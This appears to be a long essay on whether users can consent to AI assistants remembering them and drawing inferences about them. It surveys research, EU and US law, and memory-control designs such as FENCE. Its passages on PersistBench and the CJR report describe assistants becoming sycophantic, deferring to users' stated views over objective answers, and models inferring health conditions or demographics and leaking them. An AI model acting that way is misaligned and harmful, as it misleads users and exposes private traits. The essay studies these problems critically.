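*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what a system extracts from a user's messages and what it then infers. In the paper's example, Alice asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. She hasn't described her role at work, her health or her relationship with her manager, but a model can plausibly infer something about all three.

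Summaries often contain conclusions. A system that shortens the fact "she quarrelled with her sister in March" can easily produce the judgement "she has a difficult relationship with her sister". Dash and colleagues give the example of a ChatGPT memory that records a user's fear of failure over career decisions. The wording doesn't show whether the user said this or ChatGPT inferred it.

An assistant can also use an inference it never saved. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on invented users whose memories contained records that pointed to a sensitive fact, such as a health condition, without stating it. The models then replied to routine messages on the users' behalf. In one illustration, the reply to a travel coordinator asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, which suggests diabetes. The model worked out these needs from the records while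 writing the reply. Mistral's promise not to save inferences therefore wouldn't stop Vibe from making the same inference again in each conversation.

### How a model works out what nobody stated

A language model learns from its training text which words tend to go with which places, jobs and ages. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) gives the example of a comment about getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn". The comment named no city, but GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

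Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours labelling the writers' age, income, location and five other attributes. GPT-4, the best of nine models, matched the labels on its first guess 85.5% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. The researchers made the labels by reading the profiles and left out any labels they were unsure of, so the 85.5% measures agreement with careful human readers, who may have been wrong about some of the writers. After a commercial tool removed place names and other identifying details, GPT-4 still matched the location label about 55% of the time, down from about 86%.

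*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) had better evidence of users' actual traits, because 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their ChatGPT histories and reported their own age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which users explicitly described themselves, then asked a freely available model to guess these traits. They scored its guesses from 0 to 1, based on both how often it was right when it named a group and what share of that group's members it found.

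| What the model guessed | Its score | Score for always giving the commonest answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Among users whose country or gender the model identified correctly, it typically needed only the first 5% of their history, the smallest portion tested. The country score may be inflated, because the filter targeted statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, and so probably left in some place names.

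The model's errors followed stereotypes. It tended to infer that users who asked technical questions were male and that users with fluent English were American. It classified 165 of 360 women as men and correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. The same process that exposes people who fit a stereotype therefore describes others falsely, and they would want to correct the description if they knew about it.

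Personality is harder to infer than country or gender. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites two studies in which traits inferred from people's writing correlated with their own questionnaire answers at roughly 0.25 to 0.40. If the scores follow a bell curve, a system that accurate would put someone on the correct side of average about 58% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used 555 interviews and found that giving models longer passages didn't make their judgements of individual traits more accurate. Newer models may do better, but an inference like "looks for reassurance" is closer to these traits than to a country of residence.

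Users themselves are more impressed by such conclusions. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that drew conclusions about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their own chat histories, and the users judged 77% of the 215 conclusions accurate. But people tend to accept vague descriptions of their character, which is partly why horoscopes seem to fit, so the true figure could be lower. None of these studies compared a model's conclusion about a relationship with the accounts of both people in it.

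### The case against consenting to an inferred profile

The argument that nobody can consent to such conclusions has four premises:

1. When the company asks for consent, the conclusions don't exist yet.
2. They emerge from many remarks that look harmless one at a time.
3. They often concern other people, who have agreed to nothing.
4. The party asking is one that the user has come to trust.

Even if all four are true, they could support either of two claims. The weaker claim is that consent given once, in advance, can't cover the profile, but consent requested later might. The stronger claim is that consent can't cover it at any time, so a company would need another justification for keeping the profile or have to do without one.

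### Agreeing to a result before anyone knows it

Ana can consent to a blood test without knowing the result, provided she understands what the test looks for. An assistant could ask permission in the same way to draw conclusions about particular subjects. Monteiro and colleagues sorted the conclusions they studied into identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. On a five-point scale, users rated their comfort with the AI platform using a conclusion about their interests at 4.17 on average, and one about their relationships at 3.11. A person with those preferences could sensibly allow conclusions about interests and refuse those about relationships before any existed.

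A laboratory testing for anaemia won't report that the patient is lonely, but a general-purpose assistant isn't limited to a fixed question and could conclude almost anything. A participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study read that she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows." Letting people give permission by subject wouldn't prevent all such surprises. Ratings varied so much within each category of conclusion that Monteiro and colleagues warn against banning whole categories, since this would block conclusions that people welcome.

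Telling people in advance what sort of conclusions to expect would probably still help, because surprise may be part of the harm. Participants gave an average comfort rating of 1.74 to conclusions they found both intrusive and surprising, and 3.17 to those they found intrusive but not surprising. There were only 23 conclusions of the first kind and 12 of the second, and the surprising ones may have been worse in other ways too.

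Given this premise, a person cannot consent in advance to a particular conclusion. Ana could still agree beforehand to a reasonably narrow kind of conclusion, or decide about a particular one after the system has drawn it.

### Remarks that look harmless one at a time

If Ana could tell which remarks were revealing, she could leave them out. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in 240 American adults. Each participant read four short texts, from each of which a model could infer one of eight attributes, such as occupation or place of birth. On average, participants recognised the attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best with location (67%) and worst with occupation (21%).

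Participants then learned which attribute a text revealed and tried to rewrite the text to hide it. They succeeded 28% of the time. In one text, a taxi driver wrote that people respected "me driving them around more" after the driver turned 30. A participant rewrote this to say that people took the writer more seriously "when I gave them rides", which still revealed the job.

The texts were artificial, and participants may not have tried their hardest to hide a stranger's details. In other ways their task was easier than Ana's, because they knew to look for clues and had only a few lines to check. Ana's clues are spread over eight months of letters, and she has no reason to look for them.

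A defender of consent can reply that Ana needn't predict the conclusion. Someone who keeps a diary for years knows that it will reveal things no single page does, even without knowing which things. Consent requires only substantial understanding, and knowing this much may be enough to give a general permission. But a diarist can reread the diary and see the pattern, while the assistant's user may never see what the system inferred from the chats.

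This premise is most damaging to the idea of approving memories one by one. Ana could approve every fact the assistant wanted to save and never see the conclusion it drew from them all. Approving the separate facts therefore can't substitute for consenting to the combined picture. She could still consent to that picture later, but she would need to see it from time to time and decide about it.

### The sister who agreed to nothing

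Ana can't consent for her sister, no matter when or how often Ana is asked, so the stronger claim is correct here.

This doesn't mean the assistant must refuse to hear about Ana's sister. People don't need permission to discuss their relatives with friends. Genetic tests also reveal things about a patient's relatives, and doctors don't let those relatives forbid the test. Ana has a good claim to help with her letter, and the assistant can't help without knowing that her sister is hurt about the missed visit.

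That claim covers the letter, but it hardly covers a lasting file on the sister. The instructions for Meta's Muse call for pages on each friend and relative, which is far more than most requests for help need. If the assistant combined the quarrel with an email from the sister and remarks from a mutual friend, it might conclude that she was depressed or her marriage was in trouble. She would have no chance to explain that she was just busy that spring.

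Ana's sister might be identifiable even if Ana leaves out her name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent with internet access could identify people behind pseudonymous profiles and conversations with few mistakes. The agent worked from people's own words, though, and what Ana says about her sister would usually give it less evidence. Researchers have also paid the problem little attention. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks that don't come from memorised training data, only 5.8% of published work covers the inference of sensitive attributes from indirect evidence, which is the risk that includes the paper's discussion of bystanders.

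An inference such as "Ana and her sister are estranged" describes both women, so neither can fully authorise it. Ana can consent to the effect on her own privacy, but limits on the company have to protect her sister's. A reasonable limit would be to use what Ana says about her sister only for the task at hand, without keeping a separate profile of the sister.

### Trusting the one who asks

A request from an assistant differs from a request from a stranger. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed thought being remembered would feel like dealing with "someone who knows you", with "a sense of closeness". Chen and colleagues found that users saw ChatGPT's memory as good for building a relationship. Monteiro and colleagues' participants trusted the AI company much more than outsiders. Their average comfort with its use of conclusions about them was 3.75, compared with 2.58 for advertisers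 and 2.34 for other companies' tools that act on the user's behalf.

Trust doesn't normally invalidate consent. Patients agree to operations because they trust the surgeon, and their consent would be worse if they didn't. Trust causes trouble when people place it in the wrong party or can't refuse without losing something they depend on. Ana may trust the assistant because it has been patient and helpful with her letters, but the company decides what happens to her profile. Someone who relies on Replika for company every evening may agree to let it remember more because refusing feels like losing a friend. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes agents that keep a running, correctable model of a person, and lists dependence and manipulation among the risks of long acquaintance.

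The profile could also influence the answer. If an assistant has concluded that Ana looks for reassurance, it can phrase its request to remember more in a reassuring way, even if no designer intended this. Researchers have tested a related effect, in which remembered information makes an assistant more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short lists of memories about invented users, followed by a question. In 200 tests, the question called for an objective answer, and the memories included something like a belief or a claim to expertise. Another model graded the answers. A model failed a test if any of its three answers deferred to the user's views, and the median model failed 97% of these tests. In 200 other tests, which checked whether irrelevant memories affected the answer, the median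 failure rate was 53%.

These rates don't measure how often assistants go wrong in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memory and question that made models fail, and kept the ones that also caused failures in models outside the search. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The study does give good evidence that memory contributes to the problem. Switching memory off substantially reduced the failures, and giving the models memories from unrelated tests cut the irrelevant intrusions to between a half and a twelfth of their previous rate.

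Filtering out memories that didn't closely resemble the question reduced sycophantic failures from 88% to 14%. But in separate tests where memories were useful, filtering increased failures to use them properly from 20% to 97%.

CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at MIT and Penn State examined 38 people's interactions with several models. They found more sycophancy with memory on, and saw assistants reflect people's political views back at them when explaining the news. CJR also reports research in *Science* in which people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use those models again. If people like the answers memory produces partly because those answers flatter them, then Ana's satisfaction in November is weaker evidence that the profile serves her well.

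There is less evidence about whether attachment makes people disclose more or refuse less. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which chatbots' fluent, humanlike manner led people to reveal more than they had meant to, but that manner can affect people who have only just met a chatbot, before they become attached to it. Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues asked people how they saw memory, but they didn't measure whether those who felt close to an assistant found it harder to switch memory off. The question matters most for companion apps. Researchers could study it by randomly assigning new users to be asked to consent to memory either on the first day or after three months, then comparing how many refuse.

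A user asked for consent on the first day isn't attached to the assistant but has no idea what it will conclude. Months later, the user could judge real conclusions but may find it hard to say no. A company can reduce both problems by asking at both times, and by making the later request in a plain company notice instead of in the assistant's friendly voice. Trust therefore makes consent less reliable, especially for dependent users, but not impossible.

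### The friend's opinion and the doctor's notes

A friend who had read Ana's letters would probably also notice that she looks for reassurance, and nobody thinks the friend would need permission. A doctor forms impressions too and may write "anxious" in the notes without asking. One could fairly ask why an assistant should need consent to do the same.

The comparison with a friend works well for impressions formed during a single conversation. If Ana sounds worried about a letter, an assistant that replies gently does what any considerate listener would. The comparison fits a lasting profile less well. Chen and colleagues' interviewees thought that ChatGPT's memory, unlike a person's, never forgot, kept more detail and had no emotions. Ana can also see from a friend's face what the friend thinks of her, and can dispute it. And a friend who has known her for years has seen her in situations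 where she needed no reassurance, while she mostly turns to the assistant when she wants help.

An assistant can reveal a sensitive fact about its user without stating it. Huang and colleagues tested five assistants on replies to third parties. When told to protect privacy, three of them (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) stated the user's sensitive attribute outright in fewer than 1% of cases. But another model, given three guesses and only the incoming message and the reply, could still work out the attribute in 16% to 25% of cases, after allowing for lucky guesses. The users were invented. A case counted if any one of five replies gave the attribute away, so the rate for a single real email would be lower.

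A doctor's notes are a better comparison for the written profile. Patients seldom consent to each impression in their notes, but the doctor owes them confidentiality, uses the notes for their care, and in many countries must let them read the notes. An assistant's profile has fewer of these protections, and the company may want to use it for other purposes, such as advertising. The comparison suggests that a company could draw modest conclusions about a person without asking each time, if it accepted duties like the doctor's.

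### What the law makes of an inference

European courts have gradually extended data protection law to conclusions about people. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, even though they are the examiner's opinion. By the same reasoning, a note that Ana looks for reassurance is her personal data, and she can ask for a copy.

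The court has since ruled on inferences about sensitive matters. In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian law under which an official body published the names of public servants' partners online. Because a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, the court treated the names as sensitive data. In its 2023 judgment on Meta, it said that the ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. In 2024 it held that orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and might be for somebody else.

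None of these cases involved an AI assistant, but the reasoning seems to apply. If an assistant concludes from a series of recipe questions that Ana has coeliac disease, the company probably needs her explicit consent to keep that conclusion, even if it is wrong because she was cooking for a friend. The law would then require the strictest form of consent for conclusions that are especially hard to foresee. A company could respond by asking beforehand for consent to health conclusions in general, as Claude does when a sensitive topic first comes up, or by preventing the system from drawing them. The court's approach may also be too broad to apply literally, because a determined reader can deduce something sensitive from almost any long conversation.

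Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law gives people too little say over how companies evaluate them. They pointed out that the court had held in 2014 that the legal analysis in an immigration file wasn't itself the applicant's personal data, and had made clear in the 2017 examination case that the right to correct data didn't let candidates change their wrong answers. Zaman and Garimella rely on this work when they write that the GDPR offers "virtually no protection" for inferred data. That is too strong after the rulings of 2022 and 2024, but the law still has no general test of when a company may draw a particular conclusion about someone.

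Wachter and Mittelstadt propose such a test for "high-risk" inferences, which damage a person's privacy or reputation, or can't easily be verified but still guide important decisions. Before judging Ana's character from her private letters, a company would have to explain why the letters are an acceptable basis, why her character is relevant to planning a holiday, and whether the method is reliable. She could challenge the conclusion afterwards. With correlations of 0.25 to 0.40 for personality, the company might well fail on reliability. It is less clear whether the proposal would cover her case, because a holiday suggestion isn't an important decision. A conclusion about her illness or an estrangement would be more likely to count as damaging her privacy.

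California's privacy statute covers inferences used to profile a consumer, and the state's attorney general confirmed in a 2022 opinion that consumers who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to see these inferences, including ones the business generated itself. The business doesn't have to reveal its method. The right to delete is weaker because it covers information collected *from* the consumer, and a company could argue that it created the inference itself. The right to limit the use of sensitive information applies only where a business uses that information to infer characteristics. It might not cover an assistant that remembers Ana's illness only to avoid asking again, but it would cover one that builds a picture of her health.

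In principle, Ana's sister has legal rights too. The GDPR requires a company to inform people whose data it got from someone else, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A company that knows her only as "my sister" would probably rely on that exception. She could ask for a copy of what the company holds about her, but she would have to suspect that it held something and convince the company that she was Ana's sister.

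### Deciding after the system has concluded

If Ana can't approve a conclusion before it exists, the company could show it to her afterwards. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study mostly enjoyed seeing conclusions about themselves, and described feeling interested far more often than upset. The study's tool linked each conclusion to the messages behind it, which helped people see where it had gone wrong. In one case, it had taken a detail from a pasted job advertisement as a fact about the applicant. In another, it had treated a single request as a habit, and the participant wanted to be able to reply, "chat, you're wrong".

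Letting people see and correct an assistant's conclusions deals well with errors, but people can also object to accurate conclusions. Participants rated 22 of the 215 conclusions as both inaccurate and uncomfortable, and another 15 as accurate but uncomfortable. One of those 15 was about a participant's gender identity and was drawn from legal records. A right to correct doesn't help that participant, because the conclusion was accurate. Participants also thought that 23 of the 166 accurate conclusions weren't useful for the system to know.

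Disputing a conclusion can also put the burden on the wrong person. Ana knows better than the system whether she was ill, but she may be no better than a friend at judging whether she looks for reassurance, and she might find it humiliating to argue the point with software. She shouldn't have to prove the conclusion false to stop the assistant from using it. It is enough for a user to say "don't treat me that way." Monteiro and colleagues accordingly suggest letting people restrict a conclusion or have it expire, as well as correct it.

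Showing people conclusions about themselves can hurt them. For one participant, reading about her perseverance through caregiving and study brought back memories of those struggles. The South Tyrol biobank let participants choose which personal results to hear about, and an assistant could offer the same choice. Someone who would rather not read about their own loneliness could ask the system not to draw such conclusions at all.

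Giving a user control over a conclusion after the assistant has drawn it can replace advance consent when the conclusion is minor, the user sees it, and the company hasn't yet used it for anything else. A guess that Ana likes short walks meets those conditions if the assistant mentions it along with its first suggestion. A conclusion about her illness doesn't, because the assistant may already have revealed it in an email to a hotel by the time she sees it. Before the assistant drew conclusions about her health, character or family, the company would need her permission for that kind of conclusion, and she would need a chance to review the result later. Her silence after seeing it wouldn't count as agreement.

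Ana can read, restrict or delete only the conclusions that the system writes down, not those a model infers afresh for each reply. For the latter, the company could have the assistant give its reason in the reply ("I suggested short days because you were ill in March"), although a model's explanation may differ from what actually influenced its answer.

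## Which ways of asking leave people better informed?

A company that wants informed consent to being remembered has to decide when to ask, how much each answer covers and how long the answer lasts. Six designs make these choices differently. Some already exist in assistants or phones, and researchers have proposed or built the others.

| Design | How it works | Burden on the user | Main weakness |
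| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking at each save | The assistant stores nothing until the user approves it | About one request a month for an average ChatGPT user, more for heavy users | It interrupts a task and shows one item at a time |
| Notice with undo | The assistant stores the item, then shows a notice with a way to remove it | A glance | An unnoticed item stays |
| Periodic review | Every few months the user sees what has built up | A few minutes each time | The list may be incomplete, and people may skip it |
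| Expiring permission | The permission, or the stored item, lapses after a set time | Answering again, or repeating oneself | No single period suits every fact |
| Separate permission to store and to use | The user can let the assistant keep a fact but limit where it draws on it | More decisions per fact | The system has to judge each situation |
| Standing rule | The user decides once about a whole category | A few minutes at the start | The system has to recognise the category |

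### Approving first, or undoing later

Several of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to decide what the assistant added to its memory. The researchers proposed a "review and commit" step, in which each new memory waits until the user approves, edits or rejects it. The assistant would also present its important conclusions as guesses for the user to confirm. The researchers didn't build this, and they warned that more control can mean more effort and fatigue.

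A user who approves items one by one never sees the combined result. At about one request a month, this matters more than the number of requests. The wording of the request matters too. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, warn that AI agents might subtly nudge people towards approving.

A notice with an undo button takes people less effort, but it works only if they see the notice and the undo succeeds. Many people don't look for a button. When Xu and colleagues asked 15 people to deal with something they didn't want an assistant to remember, three found the memory page and seven typed a request to the assistant instead.

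In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) tested how well such typed requests work on five memory systems for AI agents, mostly components that developers can add to their own products. A simulated user made 100 requests to delete a fact. The researchers' own prototype, MilaMem, carried out 47, another system carried out 19, and the other three carried out none. Requests to correct a fact succeeded less than 4% of the time in every system. Even when MilaMem succeeded, it only hid the fact from later searches and kept a copy in its log.

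Some of these systems had no way to act on a typed request, and one can delete a record by its number, but the test didn't use that method. An undo button attached to the entry should therefore be more dependable than a typed request, though the FORGETMENOT audit found that menus can fail too.

### Reviews and expiry dates

A periodic review can show people the conclusions an assistant has drawn as well as the facts behind them. Phone users returned to their privacy settings when a specific notice reminded them, but nobody seems to have tested regular reviews of an assistant's memory. The review should draw on the stored record, because a model's own account of its memory is less reliable. When Goel and colleagues had agents report what their memories held on a topic, the reports scored between 66% and 84% for completeness and accuracy.

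A user who closes the review unread has approved nothing, so the company still has to decide what happens to the items on it. It can give them an expiry date. Android phones, for example, withdraw sensitive permissions from apps that the owner hasn't opened for months, and the owner can grant them again if they return to the app. People who forget about a permission therefore share less without any extra clicks.

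Either the permission to remember a fact or the stored fact itself could expire. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees wanted a "timed deletion function", and another wanted to separate recent memory from long-term memory. An assistant could reasonably forget Ana's illness after three months, but forgetting a nut allergy on the same schedule would be dangerous. Different kinds of fact need different periods, and whoever sets them has to guess. Letting a permission expire also does little good if it only brings up another consent box, since people may renew it out of habit.

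### Keeping a fact and using it

Ana might want the assistant to remember her illness when she writes to her doctor, but not when it emails a hotel. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees similarly asked to use "this part of the memory and not other parts". ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" is a crude version of this kind of control.

Goel and colleagues tested a limit on use by adding a filter to MilaMem that passed sensitive information to the agent only when the task clearly needed it. The agent wrote messages on behalf of invented users in 729 tasks. Without the filter, 57.6% of the messages revealed at least one detail that should have stayed private. With the filter, 31.8% did, while the share of messages rated helpful fell from 74.9% to 70.1%. That seems a good tradeoff, although nearly a third of the messages still revealed too much. The researchers wrote the filter's rule themselves,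 so the test doesn't show whether a system would follow a user's own instructions about how their information is used.

An assistant could also predict when people want it to use a memory. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair used their personal memories and the other didn't. When the model had ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9% of the time. When the instructions encouraged it to use memories wherever it could, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had picked questions where memory changed the answer a lot, so everyday results may differ. Still, people don't always want an assistant to use a memory in a particular answer, even if the memory is useful.

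The researchers then trained a model on the clearest preferences. It predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data 72.8% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "without memory". That is close to people's own consistency: ten participants who came back three days later repeated their clear choices about 74% of the time. But the two strongest predictors were how many headings an answer had and how long it was, which have little to do with privacy.

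The paper warns against treating a predicted preference as consent to collect, keep or disclose personal information, because preferences learned from many people may not match one person's expectations. As with phone permissions, even a perfect prediction wouldn't amount to agreement. Prediction is better suited to choosing which memories, among those a user has already permitted, would improve a given answer.

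### FENCE and the standing rule

Xu and colleagues, who proposed the standing rule, published a working version called FENCE in October 2026. They first surveyed 146 American adults who had wanted an AI to forget something, and collected 179 such incidents. The sample can't show how common the wish is, because the researchers recruited only people who had felt it.

They sorted the incidents into 15 categories. Besides those that resemble what the law treats as sensitive data, such as health, ethnic background and ideological beliefs, the categories include negative self-image, emotional vulnerability, tensions with friends or colleagues, and career matters such as looking for a new job while still employed. The last 50 participants added no new category, so the list probably covers most of what people like them would name. Ana's quarrel would fall under family information, and the conclusion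 that she looks for reassurance comes close to emotional vulnerability. Neither is on Claude's published list of sensitive topics.

FENCE then works like this:

1. Before the first conversation, the user sees the 15 categories, all selected for protection, and deselects any that the assistant may remember.
2. A small language model checks each message against the user's categories.
3. If a message matches, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory. The assistant can still use it to answer, and a banner names the categories that matched.
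4. FENCE deletes the conversation after 24 hours unless the user extends the period, keeps the chat in the history without remembering it, or allows it into memory.

The approach depends on how well the second step works. Three researchers labelled 1,300 test messages, most of them artificial, and a label counted as correct if a majority chose it. The model in FENCE found 82% of the correct labels, but about a third of the labels it applied were wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a larger model, found 94%, with about as many false alarms.

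Xu and colleagues accept false alarms because a user can restore something that FENCE wrongly excluded, whereas an unwanted memory is hard to undo. That is a good argument for keeping doubtful items out of memory, but not for the timer, which permanently deletes a wrongly flagged conversation after a day. If Ana missed the countdown, she would lose her letter to her sister, including the drafts.

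Participants found other awkward cases. One pointed out that a novelist may want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past, even though FENCE would correctly recognise it as sensitive. The same person noted that some chats run for months or years, so excluding a whole chat because of one remark would lose a lot.

FENCE was tested with 15 people, who each did the same task with ordinary memory controls and with FENCE added, in varying order. Each participant's task was a fictional version of something they had once wanted forgotten. Twelve rated FENCE's handling of memory as easier to understand, and the median rating rose from 3.5 to 4.5. Ratings of trust and ease of use also rose. Mental effort fell slightly, but the difference was too uncertain to count as a finding.

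The most persuasive result is that 12 of the 15 participants didn't find the ordinary memory page on their own, even though their task was to manage something they wanted forgotten. Politeness towards the researchers can't easily explain that. The ratings are weaker evidence, because people judged their own understanding and nobody tested whether their beliefs about the memory were correct. They also spent only about an hour with the system, and its designers were the ones showing it to them. The study gives reasonable grounds for thinking that people who want something forgotten can understand a rule about categories, but it can't show whether they would keep the rule up to date for a year or notice when it failed.

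The study offers one encouraging hint that people may change defaults. Only four of the 15 participants protected all 15 categories, so the other 11 presumably deselected at least one, whereas most visitors to the German shopping site submitted pre-ticked cookie boxes unchanged. But a researcher was watching the participants, and choosing categories was part of their task.

A standing rule also works only if the memory system obeys it. Goel and colleagues tested this with 96 one-sentence facts in 12 categories and 12 rules, each of which forbade storing facts from one category ("Do not retain the user's health information"). They tried every fact under every rule, so each fact was forbidden under one rule and allowed under the other 11. This meant a system couldn't do well by avoiding everything that looked sensitive.

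MilaMem returned all 96 forbidden facts when it had no way to enforce the rules. When it could enforce them, it returned at most 15, but it also lost 164 of the 1,056 facts it should have kept. The other systems in the test could not accept such rules. The researchers did not test whether any system asks for approval when a user has told it to.

In both studies, about one forbidden item in six got through. A user who has chosen "never keep health information" could easily believe that the assistant holds none, and would be more confidently wrong than someone who had made no choice. Xu and colleagues suggest that companies publish the definition of each category, examples of borderline cases and how reliably their systems detect it, which would help users see that a standing rule is not a guarantee.

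### Choosing how to be asked

Some people want to decide about each use of their data, while others would rather decide once. Ploug and Holm, the ethicists who raised the problem of expiring consent, proposed *meta-consent* for research on health data, in which people state in advance how they want to be asked. They can choose to be asked before each study, give broad consent to an area of research, allow everything, or refuse everything. Their choice can vary with the kind of data and who wants it. For example, someone could let universities use their hospital records freely but require a request each time a company wanted their genetic data.

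Ploug and Holm tried this in Denmark with a smartphone app, in a proof-of-concept study published in 2017. The study showed that an app could collect such preferences, but it couldn't show whether the choices would still suit people years later, when researchers began to act on them.

With meta-consent, a user of an AI assistant could answer "keep", "never keep" or "ask me" for each category of memory, so people who find requests tiresome would get fewer than people who want more control. But a choice about future requests is more abstract than the requests it replaces. Someone who picks "keep" for family matters on the first day may be thinking only of birthdays. Meta-consent also needs a default for people who skip the question, and evidence from biobanks and cookies suggests that could be most people.

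### One signal for every website

A browser can answer for the user by sending each website a short code that indicates their preference. An early version called Do Not Track failed, mainly because websites were free to ignore it. California law requires businesses to treat its successor, Global Privacy Control, as a request not to sell or share the user's data. Another California law, passed in 2025, requires browsers to offer such a setting from January 2027.

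In November 2025, the European Commission made a more ambitious proposal, to add two articles to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, Article 88a would take over the rules on cookies, and Article 88b would let people consent, refuse or object through automated signals. TechSpot's *Europe wants to kill the cookie pop-ups they created* reports that users would be able to answer with one click, and websites would have to honour the answer for at least six months. The Commission wanted to "limit consent fatigue", White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

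The member states removed both articles. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the position they agreed on 21 October lists six purposes for which cookies need no consent, including measuring ads matched only to the page they appear on. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again.

The dispute isn't simply between companies and privacy groups. The privacy organisation noyb blamed Google and governments, including Germany's and France's, for blocking the signal. Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* reports that 19 groups urged lawmakers in September to adopt the Commission's proposal. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) adds that they wanted signals to bind each company for each purpose, which would make the signal a form of tiered consent.

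In a joint position published by the Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan (2026), business chambers called consent through the browser technically outdated and asked for Article 88b to be deleted. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, accepted that making refusals last was a legitimate aim, but wanted the rules to stay in the ePrivacy framework and any change to go through a full legislative proposal instead of a simplification package.

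None of this is law yet. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the European Parliament to agree on its own position in February 2027. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the Parliament's political camps were still far apart in early October. The final text could therefore bring the signal back.

The proposal concerned cookies, so it wouldn't govern memory on a company's servers. A similar signal could send "never remember health information" to every assistant Ana uses, which would save her from finding the setting in each one, but it wouldn't tell her anything new. Bećirović and colleagues make this point about browser extensions that answer cookie banners automatically, which reduce the effort without making the banners easier to understand. The four-month wait may be more useful to copy, because it would stop a company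 from wearing people down by repeating the same question.

### Limits that don't depend on an answer

The designs described so far depend on users making good choices. The law could instead limit what a company does with memory, regardless of what the user clicked. Maryland's privacy law, in force since October 2025, lets companies collect sensitive data only when strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer requested, and forbids them to sell it. A similar limit on memory could let an assistant use details of Ana's illness to write her letter but forbid it to keep them.

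Other proposals would change the defaults or the company's duties. Xu and colleagues argue that information useful in one conversation does not always belong in memory, so assistants should leave out protected categories unless the user makes an exception. The American law professor Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold personal data as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care and loyalty like those a doctor owes a patient. These duties could stop a company from selling Ana a more expensive subscription by using its conclusion that she looks for reassurance, even if she had once ticked a box allowing "personalisation".

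The case for these limits rests on the problems with consent. Users can't foresee what an assistant will conclude, their relatives never get a choice, and many people don't know where the settings are. A limit protects the 12 participants who didn't find the memory page as well as the three who did.

The main objection to limits is that they take choices away from people who would make them sensibly. Most of the disabled adults in Taheri and colleagues' interviews welcomed having health information kept, which a ban would prevent. Claude's refusal to store immigration status, even on request, may protect people if someone else gets into their account, but it also makes a person preparing a visa application repeat the same details in each new conversation. Whoever sets the limits also has to decide which facts are too sensitive to keep, and may decide differently from the people concerned.

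A protective default avoids much of this because users can change it. But it gives the company a reason to keep asking them to change it, so a waiting period after a refusal would help.

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposed duty of loyalty because companies already owe duties to their shareholders, who may profit from the practices that harm users. Such a duty is also vague until a court or regulator applies it, and European regulators have not yet decided even the basic legal grounds for AI memory.

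Most serious proposals mix choice with limits. Solove would keep consent as a weak permission and surround it with duties. Feng and colleagues suggest the law could require agents to let people inspect and edit the agents' memories and write their own rules, through easy-to-find controls. They also want regulators to test such requirements on users, since rules about interfaces can backfire. It seems sensible to let users decide when they can see what they are choosing and the choice mainly affects them, as with remembering a gluten allergy. Limits are more appropriate for lasting files on relatives and for uses people cannot observe.

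### Ana's nine months under two designs

Suppose Ana starts using an assistant in March, just before she writes to her sister. Under one design, it asks her before each save. Under the other, she sets standing rules on the first day and gets a review after six months. Her rules are "ask me" for health, "use only for the current task" for other people, "show me first" for conclusions about her character, and "keep" for everything else.

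| When | Asking at each save | Standing rules and a review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First day | None | 1 screen with four choices |
| March, letter to her sister | 2 requests: the quarrel, the illness | 1 request: the illness |
| Summer, message to her landlord | 1 request: a dispute about repairs | None |
| Summer, message to a friend | 1 request: the friend's move abroad | None |
| Summer, message to her manager | 2 requests: her job, the illness again | None |
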